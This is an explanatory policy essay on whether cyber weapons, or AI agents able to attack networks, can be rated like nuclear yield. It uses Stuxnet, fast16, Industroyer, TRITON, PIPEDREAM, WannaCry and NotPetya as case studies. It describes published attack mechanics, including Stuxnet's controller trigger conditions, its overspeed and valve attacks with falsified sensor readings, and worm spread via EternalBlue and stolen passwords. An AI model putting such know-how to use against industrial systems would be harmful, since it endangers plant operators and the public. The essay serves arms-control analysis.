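# Why cyber weapons cannot be rated like nuclear yield, and whether AI measures can supply a rating

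## What does a yield figure do for an arms agreement, and what would a cyber equivalent need?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test, deploy or use. To agree on a limit, the parties need a common measure of the weapons each side has. Nuclear negotiators had an unusually good one in yield, the energy a nuclear explosion releases, stated as the equivalent weight of TNT. A one-kiloton warhead releases as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, and a one-megaton warhead as much as a million tons. Cyber weapons, meaning the software and techniques used to spy on, disrupt or destroy computer systems and the machinery attached to them, have no such unit. Some states have lobbied for a cyber arms treaty since the late 1990s without finding such a unit. AI systems that can attack computers now raise the question again, because an AI system has measurable properties of its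 own, and one of those might provide a rating where no measure of the weapon itself has.

### What follows from a yield figure

Yield describes the warhead alone. A 100-kiloton warhead releases 100 kilotons over a city or over a desert, and from that one figure plus some geometry an outsider can estimate the damage. The blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. At a distance R from an explosion of yield Y, the energy per unit of volume therefore falls roughly as Y/R³. Fix the level of damage, and R must grow as the cube root of the yield:

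blast radius ∝ Y^(1/3)

A one-megaton warhead has 1,000 times the yield of a one-kiloton warhead but only ten times the blast radius. The area inside that radius grows with its square, hence as Y^(2/3). Analysts use this as a unit in its own right, equivalent megatonnage (EMT), which they work out for each warhead and then add up:

EMT = Y^(2/3), with Y in megatons

Ten 100-kiloton warheads have the same total energy as a single one-megaton warhead, but they can destroy more than twice the area, provided the areas they destroy do not overlap. The ten come to 10 × 0.1^(2/3), or about 2.15 equivalent megatons, compared with 1 for the single warhead. Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* has a similar example with eight 125-kiloton bombs, and gives this arithmetic as one reason states developed missiles that carry several warheads.

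Sources disagree on how much area one equivalent megaton destroys. Atomic Archive puts it at 80 square miles. Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* uses 20, for unprotected buildings and factories. The two figures probably reflect different definitions of destruction.

| Arsenal | Total yield (megatons) | EMT | Area at 80 sq. miles per EMT | Area at 20 sq. miles per EMT |
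|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hiroshima bomb | 0.015 | 0.06 | 5 | 1.2 |
| One 1-megaton warhead | 1 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Eight 125-kiloton warheads | 1 | 2 | 160 | 40 |
| Ten 100-kiloton warheads | 1 | 2.15 | 172 | 43 |

A fourfold disagreement about damage hardly matters here, because it multiplies every arsenal's figure by the same factor and leaves their order and ratios unchanged. This makes the unit useful to a negotiator. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025), which draws on a dataset by Kyungwon Suh, puts the strategic forces of all nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2010 on one scale. Yield is not a complete measure, though. A buried missile silo survives a blast that would flatten a factory, and the missile's accuracy matters a great deal against silos, so Suh's dataset also includes a separate index of counter-military potential.

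A rival can also measure yield from the traces an explosion leaves. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The verification measures listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation include data exchanges, seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and hydrodynamic measurement, which infers yield from the strength of the shock wave. The Reagan administration charged that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit, but statistical studies of the Soviet test sites found yields consistent with compliance. Both camps accepted that yield could be measured but disagreed about the errors in the measurements.

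A seismometer can only register an explosion, though, so it cannot measure a warhead sitting on a missile. For deployed forces, negotiators relied on counting rules, treaty provisions that assign each weapon an agreed number, whatever its true capability. Nuclear arms control therefore never depended on yield alone, but yield let both sides judge what the weapons they counted would do if used.

### The parts of a cyber operation

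The cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, divides a cyber weapon into penetration and payload. The US National Academies say a successful attack requires a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. A slightly finer division helps with measurement.

Suppose an attacker wants to cut off a town's water. The attacker first needs access, a way of reaching the utility's computers, and gets it with a contractor's stolen password. The utility's remote-control server has a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. The attacker takes control of the server with an exploit, the code or procedure that takes advantage of the vulnerability. The attacker then runs the payload, the part of an attack tool that produces the intended effect once inside the target. In this case, the payload is a set of commands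 that stops one make of pump controller. The effect, whether the taps run dry, also depends on how much water is in the tower and whether the staff can work the pumps by hand.

If the maker of the server software does not yet know about the flaw, no fix exists. The flaw is then called a zero-day, after the number of days the victim has had to respond.

If the utility cancels the contractor's password, updates the server, or replaces the pumps with another brand, the same attack tool does nothing. Cyber operations have target-dependent effects, meaning the size of the effect depends on the attacked system and its surroundings as well as on the tool.

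Two other features of cyber weapons make them hard to rate. First, spying needs the same vulnerability and access as sabotage, and according to the National Academies the two differ technically only in the payload. An inspector who found the first stages of an operation could not tell which of the two it was. Second, the payload may not exist yet. Attackers with a channel to the target can update payloads remotely, and Lin notes that in some cases a person with remote access does by hand what a payload would otherwise do. Such an operation has no finished weapon that anyone could have rated beforehand.

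### Why a cyber tool has no yield

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, a 2018 essay by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that parties to an arms agreement need some idea of each other's relative strength. For nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, they can get it by counting warheads or weighing gas. Counting doesn't work for cyber weapons because a state can regenerate its tools endlessly. Rating them doesn't work either, because some "lack universal lethality", meaning that an attacker often needs a particular tool and a particular way in for each system.

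Rating a single tool and totaling an arsenal are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Equivalent megatonnage can be added up across an arsenal. Each additional warhead adds to the total and requires a good deal of money and fissile material. A second copy of a program costs nothing, and it adds nothing against a target that the first copy has already disabled or could not affect. Even if every tool had a reliable rating, multiplying ratings by numbers of copies would not give a meaningful total for an arsenal.

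No weapon is lethal against every target. A torpedo, for example, is useless against a tank. But as Lin and Zegart (2018) explain in the *Introduction* to *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, a torpedo with a large enough warhead will damage any ship it hits, wooden or steel, and a nuclear weapon destroys whatever stands inside its crater. These effects depend on a few physical variables that outsiders can estimate. With a cyber weapon, a small change in the target's configuration can often cancel the effect altogether. The attacker therefore needs intelligence about the target that is precise, plentiful and current at the moment of use. Without it, Lin writes elsewhere, a given cyber weapon may have no effect at all.

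Rating cyber tools by the damage they do when everything about the target is right could mislead, because the highest scores would go to weapons that are harmless almost everywhere. Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*, place the instruments of attack on a spectrum from generic tools with low potential to specific tools with high potential. They argue that raising a tool's destructive potential takes more time, money and intelligence, and probably lowers the number of targets it can hit. Stuxnet, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, is at the specific end. A nuclear warhead with a bigger yield, by contrast, damages everything a smaller one would and more.

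Some generic tools are exceptions. Denial-of-service tools flood a computer or network with traffic until it can no longer respond, and they need no inside access. The volume of traffic is a physical quantity much like yield, and it threatens many targets in the same way. Kristine Rogers, a US government analyst who studied the prospects for a treaty at the Air War College, thought that states might manage to categorise and regulate some military uses of such tools. But Rogers (2010) also observed in *Resistance Is Not Futile* that their damage is temporary, because administrators eventually find a way round it. Self-spreading programs are a harder case for Rid and McBurney's hypothesis. Lin warns that where many organisations run identical software, one program can affect all of them, so a tool can be both generic and very damaging. Such a program still cannot be given a yield, because how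 far it spreads depends on how many machines share the flaw, which is again a fact about the targets.

### Proxies, and the AI systems they might rate

A quasi-yield metric would be a single number meant to rank cyber capabilities by potential damage, as yield ranks warheads. Because potential damage cannot be measured directly, any such metric has to use a measurable proxy. For ordinary cyber tools, the candidates include vulnerability severity scores and the prices buyers pay for exploits.

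AI models offer other candidate measures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model on large amounts of data. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model, and users often count it in tokens, the units of text the model reads and writes. Some developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can then run or modify this open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back.

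To attack a network, a model has to work as an agent, using tools to take a series of actions toward a goal rather than only producing text. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedure is called a harness, and the same model may do much better in one harness than in another. Testers often measure what an agent can do in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. They can also state the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

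An AI agent could arguably have something closer to a yield than a piece of code does. A program that stops one make of pump is useless against another. An agent that meets an unfamiliar pump can read the manual, look for a different flaw and write a new payload, much as Lin's human operator would, so its ability applies to more targets than a single exploit does. But the utility still determines whether a usable flaw exists and what breaks when the pumps stop.

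### Four tests for a cyber metric

Rogers held that a treaty needs insight into the parties' programmes, weapons that inspectors can measure, and terms that they can verify. A number used in an agreement has somewhat narrower requirements. It should track potential damage, stay valid across different targets, be checkable by the other side, be hard to game, and be slow to go out of date.

To track potential damage, a metric has to rank weapons in the right order and get the ratios between them roughly right. A score that sometimes ranks a nuisance above a tool that can wreck a power station is no use for setting a limit. The metric does not need to be very precise, as the disagreement over square miles per megaton shows, but it does need to cover a wide range. Lin says the effects of cyber weapons range from the "utterly insignificant" to large-scale destruction, with duration and geographic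 reach varying by many orders of magnitude.

It is hard for a single rating to hold across targets. If one tool does more damage to one network and a second tool does more damage to another, no single number can rank the two tools correctly for both networks. A rating could at best average the damage over an agreed set of targets, and the parties would have to argue over which targets to include.

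Cyber weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear ones. A state still has its warheads after showing them to an inspector, but showing its exploits gives the other side what it needs to repair the flaw, and perhaps to copy the tool, as Rogers pointed out. Searching without consent would not work either. The National Academies' *Alternative Futures*, a chapter on possible limits to cyberattack, concludes that no acceptable inspection regime would have a meaningful chance of finding such software, and that a state could easily hide the people and equipment for attack inside a larger defensive organisation. For a metric to work, a rival would have to be able to confirm it without seeing the tool.

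Rogers expected states to game an agreement through "token revelations", declaring tools that no longer work and classifying the good ones as espionage equipment outside the treaty. Ratings could also go out of date. According to *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, a 2019 article, cyber weapons are typically single-use and have a shelf life, because routine maintenance may close the flaws they rely on; yet flaws also persist for years where owners neglect to patch, and attackers may be able to produce new variants cheaply. A tool's rating could therefore collapse in a week or stay good for a decade, and its owner might not know which. Borghard and Lonergan feared that a cyber agreement could be out of date almost as soon as it was signed. By contrast, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons meant the same thing when the treaty was ratified in December 1990 as when it was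 signed in 1974.

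## Why did Stuxnet damage one plant and almost nothing else?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, built to attack the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The United States and Israel developed it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, as Aanonsen recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), drawing on investigative journalism. By the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, and the security firm Symantec had seen infections in more than 155 countries. Natanz is the only place where anyone has found signs that it broke machinery.

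Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. The plant connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the motors and valves, and engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers with a Siemens package called Step 7. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides the attack into three layers: the Windows computers that spread Stuxnet, the controllers that Stuxnet manipulated, and the physical equipment that broke. At each successive layer, there were fewer places where the attack could work.

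### From Windows to the controllers

The controllers had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program in. Every copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The program spread from there across local networks and on USB sticks, with the help of four zero-days in Windows and two stolen digital certificates that made its components look legitimate. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, thinks contractors brought it into Natanz on their laptops and also carried it to their other clients, which would explain how it spread around the world without searching the internet for computers to infect.

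On most computers, Stuxnet did little more than copy itself, report back to the attackers' servers if it could reach them, and look for Step 7. Where it found Step 7, it replaced the file that carries messages between the Windows computer and the controller. It could then read the controller's settings, add its own instructions, and hide those instructions from any engineer who looked.

Stuxnet added those instructions only to controllers that passed a series of checks, and then waited until the motors had run at certain speeds. The conditions for the attack on the centrifuges' speed were as follows.

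| What the program checked | What it required |
|---|---|
| Controller | Siemens S7-315 |
| Network hardware | A module for Profibus, a standard network for industrial equipment |
| Attached devices | At least 33 frequency converter drives, which set the speed of motors, from Vacon (Finland) or Fararo Paya (Iran) |
| Operating frequency | 807 to 1210 Hz, for about 13 days |

None of these conditions is unique to Natanz. The controller was a common model, and Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, noted that drives of this type also run vacuum pumps in high-technology industries. But few factories would have 33 such drives on one controller, made by one Finnish and one Iranian company and running at frequencies high enough to bring the drives under nuclear export controls. The code also fitted the plant's layout. A cascade at Natanz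 had 164 centrifuges, each with its own drive. The code could handle up to six Profibus modules with 31 drives each, so five modules (155 drives) would be too few for a cascade and six (186 drives) would be enough.

The 13 days come from the program's count of readings from the drives. It counted up to 60 a minute and needed 1,111,968 before it acted. Two hours after reaching that total, it set the drives to 1410 Hz for 15 minutes and then returned them to normal operation. About 27 days later it ordered them down to 2 Hz and back up to 1064 Hz over 50 minutes, and then the cycle began again.

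### Why 1410 hertz

The frequencies suited one kind of rotor. If a tube of diameter d turns f times a second, its wall moves at a speed of

v = π × d × f

The rotor of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was about 10 centimetres across. At its nominal frequency of 1064 Hz, its wall moved at 334 metres per second. At 1410 Hz the wall would move at 443 metres per second, which Albright and Stricker put at the limit of what the aluminium could withstand. The stress in the wall rises with the square of the speed, so spinning the rotor a third faster raises the stress by about three quarters. Slowing the rotor was dangerous too, because a rotor vibrates violently and can break as it passes through certain critical speeds.

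The same commands would have affected another centrifuge differently. Iran was developing a model with a wider rotor, whose wall would have moved at 642 metres per second at 1410 Hz. But that rotor was made of carbon fibre, which should survive that speed, and Albright and Stricker expected less destruction in a plant that used it, although other parts might fail. A plant could therefore pass every check in the table and still lose fewer machines.

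Stuxnet's effect was uncertain even on the IR-1 centrifuge. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) doubted that the rotors would reach 1410 Hz in 15 minutes, though they thought the lower speeds the rotors did reach might still break them. They also thought that the slow-down might reduce the speed by less than 200 Hz before it ended, and that a separate safety system might save some of the machines.

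### The earlier attack on the valves

An earlier version of Stuxnet tried to break the centrifuges with gas pressure. Someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but for years nobody understood what it was.

IR-1 centrifuges failed so often that Iran had built a protection system to keep a cascade running when individual machines broke down. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours. Each of the cascade's 15 stages also had an exhaust valve to release gas if the pressure then rose too far. A larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, ran this protection system, which the attackers used against the centrifuges.

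The checks for the valve attack were far more specific than those for the speed attack. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the program searched the labels on individual valves and sensors for ones that followed the naming scheme at Natanz. It required module names from A21 to A28, up to 18 cascades in a module, and no more than a set number of centrifuges in each stage, from two in the first to 24 in the tenth. It then scored the cascades by how closely they matched the expected equipment and chose the best six. Before attacking, it could wait about a month for the plant to settle. One condition was that between three and seven valves in a certain group had opened in the previous two days.

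Once its conditions were met, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room. It then closed valves on most of the centrifuges but left them open in the stage where gas entered, so gas kept flowing in and could not get out. Stuxnet let the pressure build until it passed five times the expected level or a time limit of at most about two hours ran out. Langner found the replayed readings only in this valve attack, though accounts of Stuxnet, including Aanonsen's, often attribute them to the speed attack. The speed attack suspended the plant's own control program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory.

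The valve attack was tailored more closely to its target than the speed attack, which made it fragile. Langner calls it so over-engineered that any change of configuration could have reduced its effect to zero, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade. It is unknown whether the attack ever broke a centrifuge. The attackers may also have wanted to avoid conspicuous damage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that by attacking six of the 18 cascades, they could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

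### A thousand centrifuges, and how much delay?

The usual figure of about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges is inferred from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the next report, in February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines around that time, presumably because they had broken.

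IR-1 centrifuges also failed for reasons unrelated to Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate at up to ten per cent a year. For a plant of that size, this would mean a little over 200 failures in three months, so a loss of 1,000 in a similar period was unusually high. Albright and colleagues considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges was to blame, but that did not explain why the machines had lasted so long before failing. President Ahmadinejad also admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Stuxnet is therefore the most likely cause, although Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of drive that the program checked for.

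The neighbouring module showed no obvious widespread damage. Iran may have replaced broken machines there quickly. It had also bought drives from German and Turkish companies, and Albright and colleagues point out that a cascade with too few Vacon or Fararo Paya drives would not have triggered the attack. If that is what happened, the brand of the drives explains why one module was damaged and another in the same plant, with identical centrifuges, was not.

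Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary more widely than estimates of the broken machines. Langner estimated a delay of two years. He called Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" by design, which wore out centrifuges and made Iran's engineers doubt themselves. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, so in his view even destroying every running machine at once would not have delayed the programme any longer. According to the Iran Times, Albright's institute found in its February 2011 follow-up that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme but had not even slowed the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute added that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all, which would make a loss of 1,000 more serious than it looks.

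Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thinks the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. Production figures give some support for doubting that Stuxnet had much impact. The rate of enrichment rose during the months when the centrifuges seem to have broken. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But nobody knows how fast it would have grown without Stuxnet, so the attack may still have caused a delay.

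Analysts of Stuxnet have the code, the inspectors' centrifuge counts and the production figures, yet their estimates of its effect range from a two-year delay to a net benefit for Iran. They also have to decide what to measure, which both sides agreed on in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. The attack's effect was substantial when measured by broken centrifuges but very small when measured by uranium produced.

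### What the attackers had to know

To hit one plant and spare others, an attacker needs enough intelligence about the plant to build a tool that can identify it. To avoid harming bystanders, the attacker must also know what else depends on the systems under attack. For example, a power controller that serves a military radar may also serve a nearby village. Stuxnet's developers had to build much of this knowledge into it because nobody could control it once it was inside a plant with no internet connection.

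Stuxnet's spread was far less precise than its payload. Other worms have done damage on every machine they reached, and the attackers could have written Stuxnet that way. But damage elsewhere would have drawn attention to the worm while they still needed it at Natanz. So Stuxnet was harmless outside Natanz partly because the attackers chose to make its code check the controller. Removing those checks would have made the weapon less discriminating, but probably not much more powerful. Its commands changed settings on two makes of drive. They might have damaged motors or pumps in a factory with the same drives, but elsewhere they would have achieved little beyond interrupting the control program.

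Besides part numbers, the attackers knew how the cascades at Natanz were laid out, how the IR-1 rotor fails, and which pressure sensors to falsify so that the exhaust valves would stay shut. Staff there were used to seeing centrifuges fail, so a few more failures would not at first look like sabotage. They also had little reason to watch the rotor speed, which normally never changed.

The attackers had to test all this. Symantec thought they would have needed a copy of the control equipment, and estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner argued that they must also have built a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas, because both attacks affect empty centrifuges quite differently. No one outside the operation has seen such a test site, but his argument from physics is good. He also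 estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. According to the National Academies, cyberattacks usually need more intelligence than physical attacks, and the cost of cyber weapons is mainly in research and development rather than in procurement, as it is for physical weapons.

A still older tool was even more selective. In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, a program from 2005. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it falsified the results of engineering calculations and spread through a facility so that every computer would give the same wrong answer. Symantec's *Fast16* identified the tool's targets as two programs for simulating explosions. The tool acted only when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb. According to Zero Day's *Experts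 Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it then showed engineers a false, lower pressure in the uranium core, as if the design had failed. An engineer who used the same software to simulate a car crash would have noticed nothing. To keep up with the target, fast16's makers included code tailored to up to ten different builds of the simulation software.

### What others could reuse

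Although Stuxnet was built for a specific target, Langner warned that its techniques could be used against others. Anyone who studied the program could learn how to place code at the start of a controller's main routine, feed the legitimate program false sensor readings, or recalibrate a sensor so that it reports a dangerous pressure as normal. Several of these techniques rely on intended features of the equipment, which manufacturers cannot remove as quickly as they fix a bug. Stuxnet also used a Windows shortcut flaw, which Microsoft patched within weeks of its discovery, but Langner found that some of the controller weaknesses still had no patch in late 2013.

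Langner also expected later attackers to prefer easier targets. Enrichment plants are rare and secret, but power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, often in nearly identical configurations. Most of what an engineer learns at one site applies to the next. Attackers could use less sophisticated and less reliable attacks to hit more targets. Langner argued that disabling one substation achieves little, but disabling many at once could bring down a grid.

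### Tools for a class of targets

Four later tools test this prediction. In December 2016, attackers used one of them, Industroyer, to cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. Its modules could issue commands in four communication standards that grid operators use in many countries, so in principle it could open circuit breakers at many substations. The attackers still had to break into the grid company's network and find out which devices to address, although one module could try a range of addresses by itself. They also brought a program to disable the relays that protect grid equipment, but it failed because they had written the relays' network addresses in the wrong order. The security firm Dragos later argued that the attackers had hoped to cause physical damage when the operators restored power. If so, a small mistake about the target limited the attack to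 a one-hour blackout.

The successor, Industroyer2, was less general. Attackers tried to use it against a Ukrainian energy company in April 2022, but defenders stopped them. It used only one of the four standards, and its makers had written the addresses of the victim's devices into the program. ESET, the Slovak security firm that analysed it, pointed out that the attackers would have to rebuild it for every new victim. Rebuilding it is easy for someone who already has the new addresses, but getting them requires studying the site first.

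TRITON, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, attacked safety controllers, which shut down a process before it becomes dangerous. Many refineries and chemical plants use the same product line, Schneider Electric's Triconex, but the malware worked only on one model running particular firmware versions. The attackers apparently made an error, the controllers detected a fault, and the plant shut down safely. To cause an explosion, the attackers would also have had to drive the process out of its safe range, which would have required knowing its chemistry, valves and temperatures about as well as Stuxnet's makers knew the cascades at Natanz.

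The broadest of the four is PIPEDREAM, which US agencies and security firms disclosed in April 2022, before it was used in any known attack. It is a toolkit for finding industrial controllers, guessing their passwords, and changing or crashing their programs. It covers equipment from Schneider Electric and Omron, and it can also attack Codesys, software that hundreds of manufacturers build into their controllers. An attacker could probably use PIPEDREAM to stop machines at a plant by crashing their controllers, without understanding what the machines do, but would still need that understanding to break them on purpose without the operators noticing.

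How much work an attacker must do at each site thus depends mostly on the effect they want. Interruptions have become easier to repeat from one plant to another, as Langner expected, but the four tools provide no evidence that deliberate physical damage has. Anyone rating PIPEDREAM would therefore have to assume how long its users will study a plant, how well they understand its process, and how much of that study AI can do for them, since testers are now trying AI agents on simulated industrial networks.

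## Why did WannaCry and NotPetya cause damage that their code did not predict?

Stuxnet's makers wrote it to act at one plant. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017 that used the same exploit, had no such restriction and damaged hospitals, ports, banks and factories. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, a survey of losses from past cyber catastrophes, settles on $4 billion of damage for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Nobody could have worked out either figure from the code, because the damage depended heavily on the victims' networks and the people who relied on them.

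### One exploit and two worms

The exploit, EternalBlue, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It lets an attacker use a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on another machine without a password. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day. But Andy Greenberg, a journalist who wrote a book about the hackers behind NotPetya, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that hundreds of thousands of machines were probably still vulnerable.

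WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017. Each infected computer looked for others that lacked the patch and used EternalBlue to copy the program across, without anyone having to open a file. Before doing anything else on a new machine, the program tried to contact a particular web domain, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the domain until a security researcher registered it that evening, after which new copies stopped locking computers. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the attack's effect on England's National Health Service (NHS).

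NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting from M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine use to file their taxes. The attackers, whom the White House later identified as the Russian military, had broken into the servers that sent out M.E.Doc's updates, and they used an update to install NotPetya on customers' computers. From there it spread to unpatched machines using EternalBlue. It also used Mimikatz, a tool that extracts recent users' passwords from a Windows computer's memory, and tried those passwords on neighbouring machines, so it could infect patched machines too. NotPetya then encrypted each computer and demanded $300, but paying did not bring the files back, because the attackers had designed it to destroy data.

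### A model of the spread

A simple model from epidemiology shows how much the same code can vary in its effects. Suppose each infected machine tries to infect a number of others, its contacts, and some share of them is still vulnerable. On average it will infect

R = contacts per infected machine × share still vulnerable

With 10 contacts and 20% vulnerable, R is 2. One machine infects two, those two infect four, and the tenth generation adds 2^10, or 1,024, new infections. Now suppose the owners have patched more of their machines, so that only 9% are vulnerable and R is 0.9. The outbreak dies out, and the expected total, including the first machine, is

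1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

| Contacts | Share vulnerable | R | Expected result from one infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 1,024 new infections in the tenth generation |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.99 | 100 machines in all |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 10 machines in all |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 machines in all |

The code is identical in all four rows. When R is close to 1, raising the share of vulnerable machines from just 9% to 9.9% multiplies the outbreak by ten, and above 10% the outbreak can grow until it runs out of machines. An analyst who understood the worm perfectly, and knew the vulnerable share to within two percentage points, might still be unable to predict whether the outbreak would be minor or catastrophic.

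Stolen passwords make patched machines vulnerable too. If 5% of machines lack the patch, a worm that relies on EternalBlue alone and contacts 10 machines from each one it infects has an R of 0.5 and soon dies out. If stolen passwords also open 30% of the patched machines, the vulnerable share rises to about 34% and R to 3.4. In this respect NotPetya's code was more powerful than WannaCry's. But the 30% is a property of the network, since it depends on how many machines accept the same administrator's password.

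A worm's spread slows down because real networks are finite and uneven. NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and over 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). If it started from a single server, the number of infected machines doubled about every seven seconds at first. The next doubling took three and a half minutes, probably because the worm was running out of machines it could reach.

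### Patches, connections and dependence

The number of infections depends on patching and network connections. The damage from each infection depends on what people were using the machine for and who else needed it.

In the NHS, WannaCry infected only organisations with Windows computers that lacked the patch or were too old to receive it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months, and the NHS's IT agency had told hospitals in March and April to install it. Some could not easily do so because about 5 per cent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, including MRI scanners that only their suppliers could update. The flaw's severity rating did not depend on whether a hospital had installed the patch.

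But patching does not fully explain which hospitals suffered. Before the attack, the agency had inspected the security of 88 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and all 88 failed. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at only 34 trusts, 29 of them in two NHS regions. NHS England thinks WannaCry happened to reach those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher registered the domain.

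NotPetya could bring down a global company from one office because the company's computers were connected. Greenberg knows of only one computer with M.E.Doc at the shipping company Maersk, in its Odessa office, and that was enough to infect the whole network. Maersk had more than a hundred domain controllers, the servers that keep track of users and their permissions, and relied on them to back each other up. NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The advertising group WPP suffered much less damage because it had never fully integrated its systems.

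*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compiles the losses of eight large listed companies.

| Company | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Disrupted manufacturing, research and sales |
| FedEx | $400 million | Delays at its subsidiary TNT Express for more than six weeks |
| Maersk | $300 million | Had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
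| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Disrupted deliveries worldwide |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Halted production and shipping at several sites |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | Loss of its transcription service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | No email for days, delayed sales |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage |

Maersk and Merck lost similar numbers of machines, but Maersk's loss comes to about $6,000 per machine and Merck's to about $17,000. The contrast between countries is greater. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer cites the security firm ESET's finding that three quarters of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, yet he puts Ukraine's share of the $10 billion at no more than $560 million, or under 6 per cent, though dollar totals reflect little of the hardship in a poor country. In Kyiv, cash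 machines, card payments on the metro and shop tills stopped working, and the post office could not pay pensions.

Much of the harm fell on organisations that neither worm had infected. WannaCry locked 34 NHS trusts out of devices, and another 46 trusts reported disruption. Some of those 46 had shut down their own systems as a precaution, and others could not access patient records because they shared systems with an infected trust. The National Audit Office reports an estimate of 19,494 cancelled appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. When the National Audit Office published its findings, the NHS had not yet calculated the cost of the attack.

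Maersk's ships made up nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a case study by Columbia SIPA (2022). When its computers failed, 17 of its port terminals could not process the lorries arriving at their gates. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from the US government's emergency stockpile.

Crosignani and colleagues measured this cascading damage by comparing customers of the companies that NotPetya hit with similar firms that did not buy from them. They estimated conservatively that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses of the eight companies. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' own suppliers or on the customers' customers. The same number of wrecked computers can therefore cost the wider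 economy a lot or very little, depending on whether customers can buy the same products elsewhere.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

In a public statement in February 2018, the White House said only that NotPetya had caused "billions of dollars in damage". The $10 billion figure became standard after Greenberg published it in *Wired* later that year as a White House estimate. Nobody seems to have published the calculation behind it.

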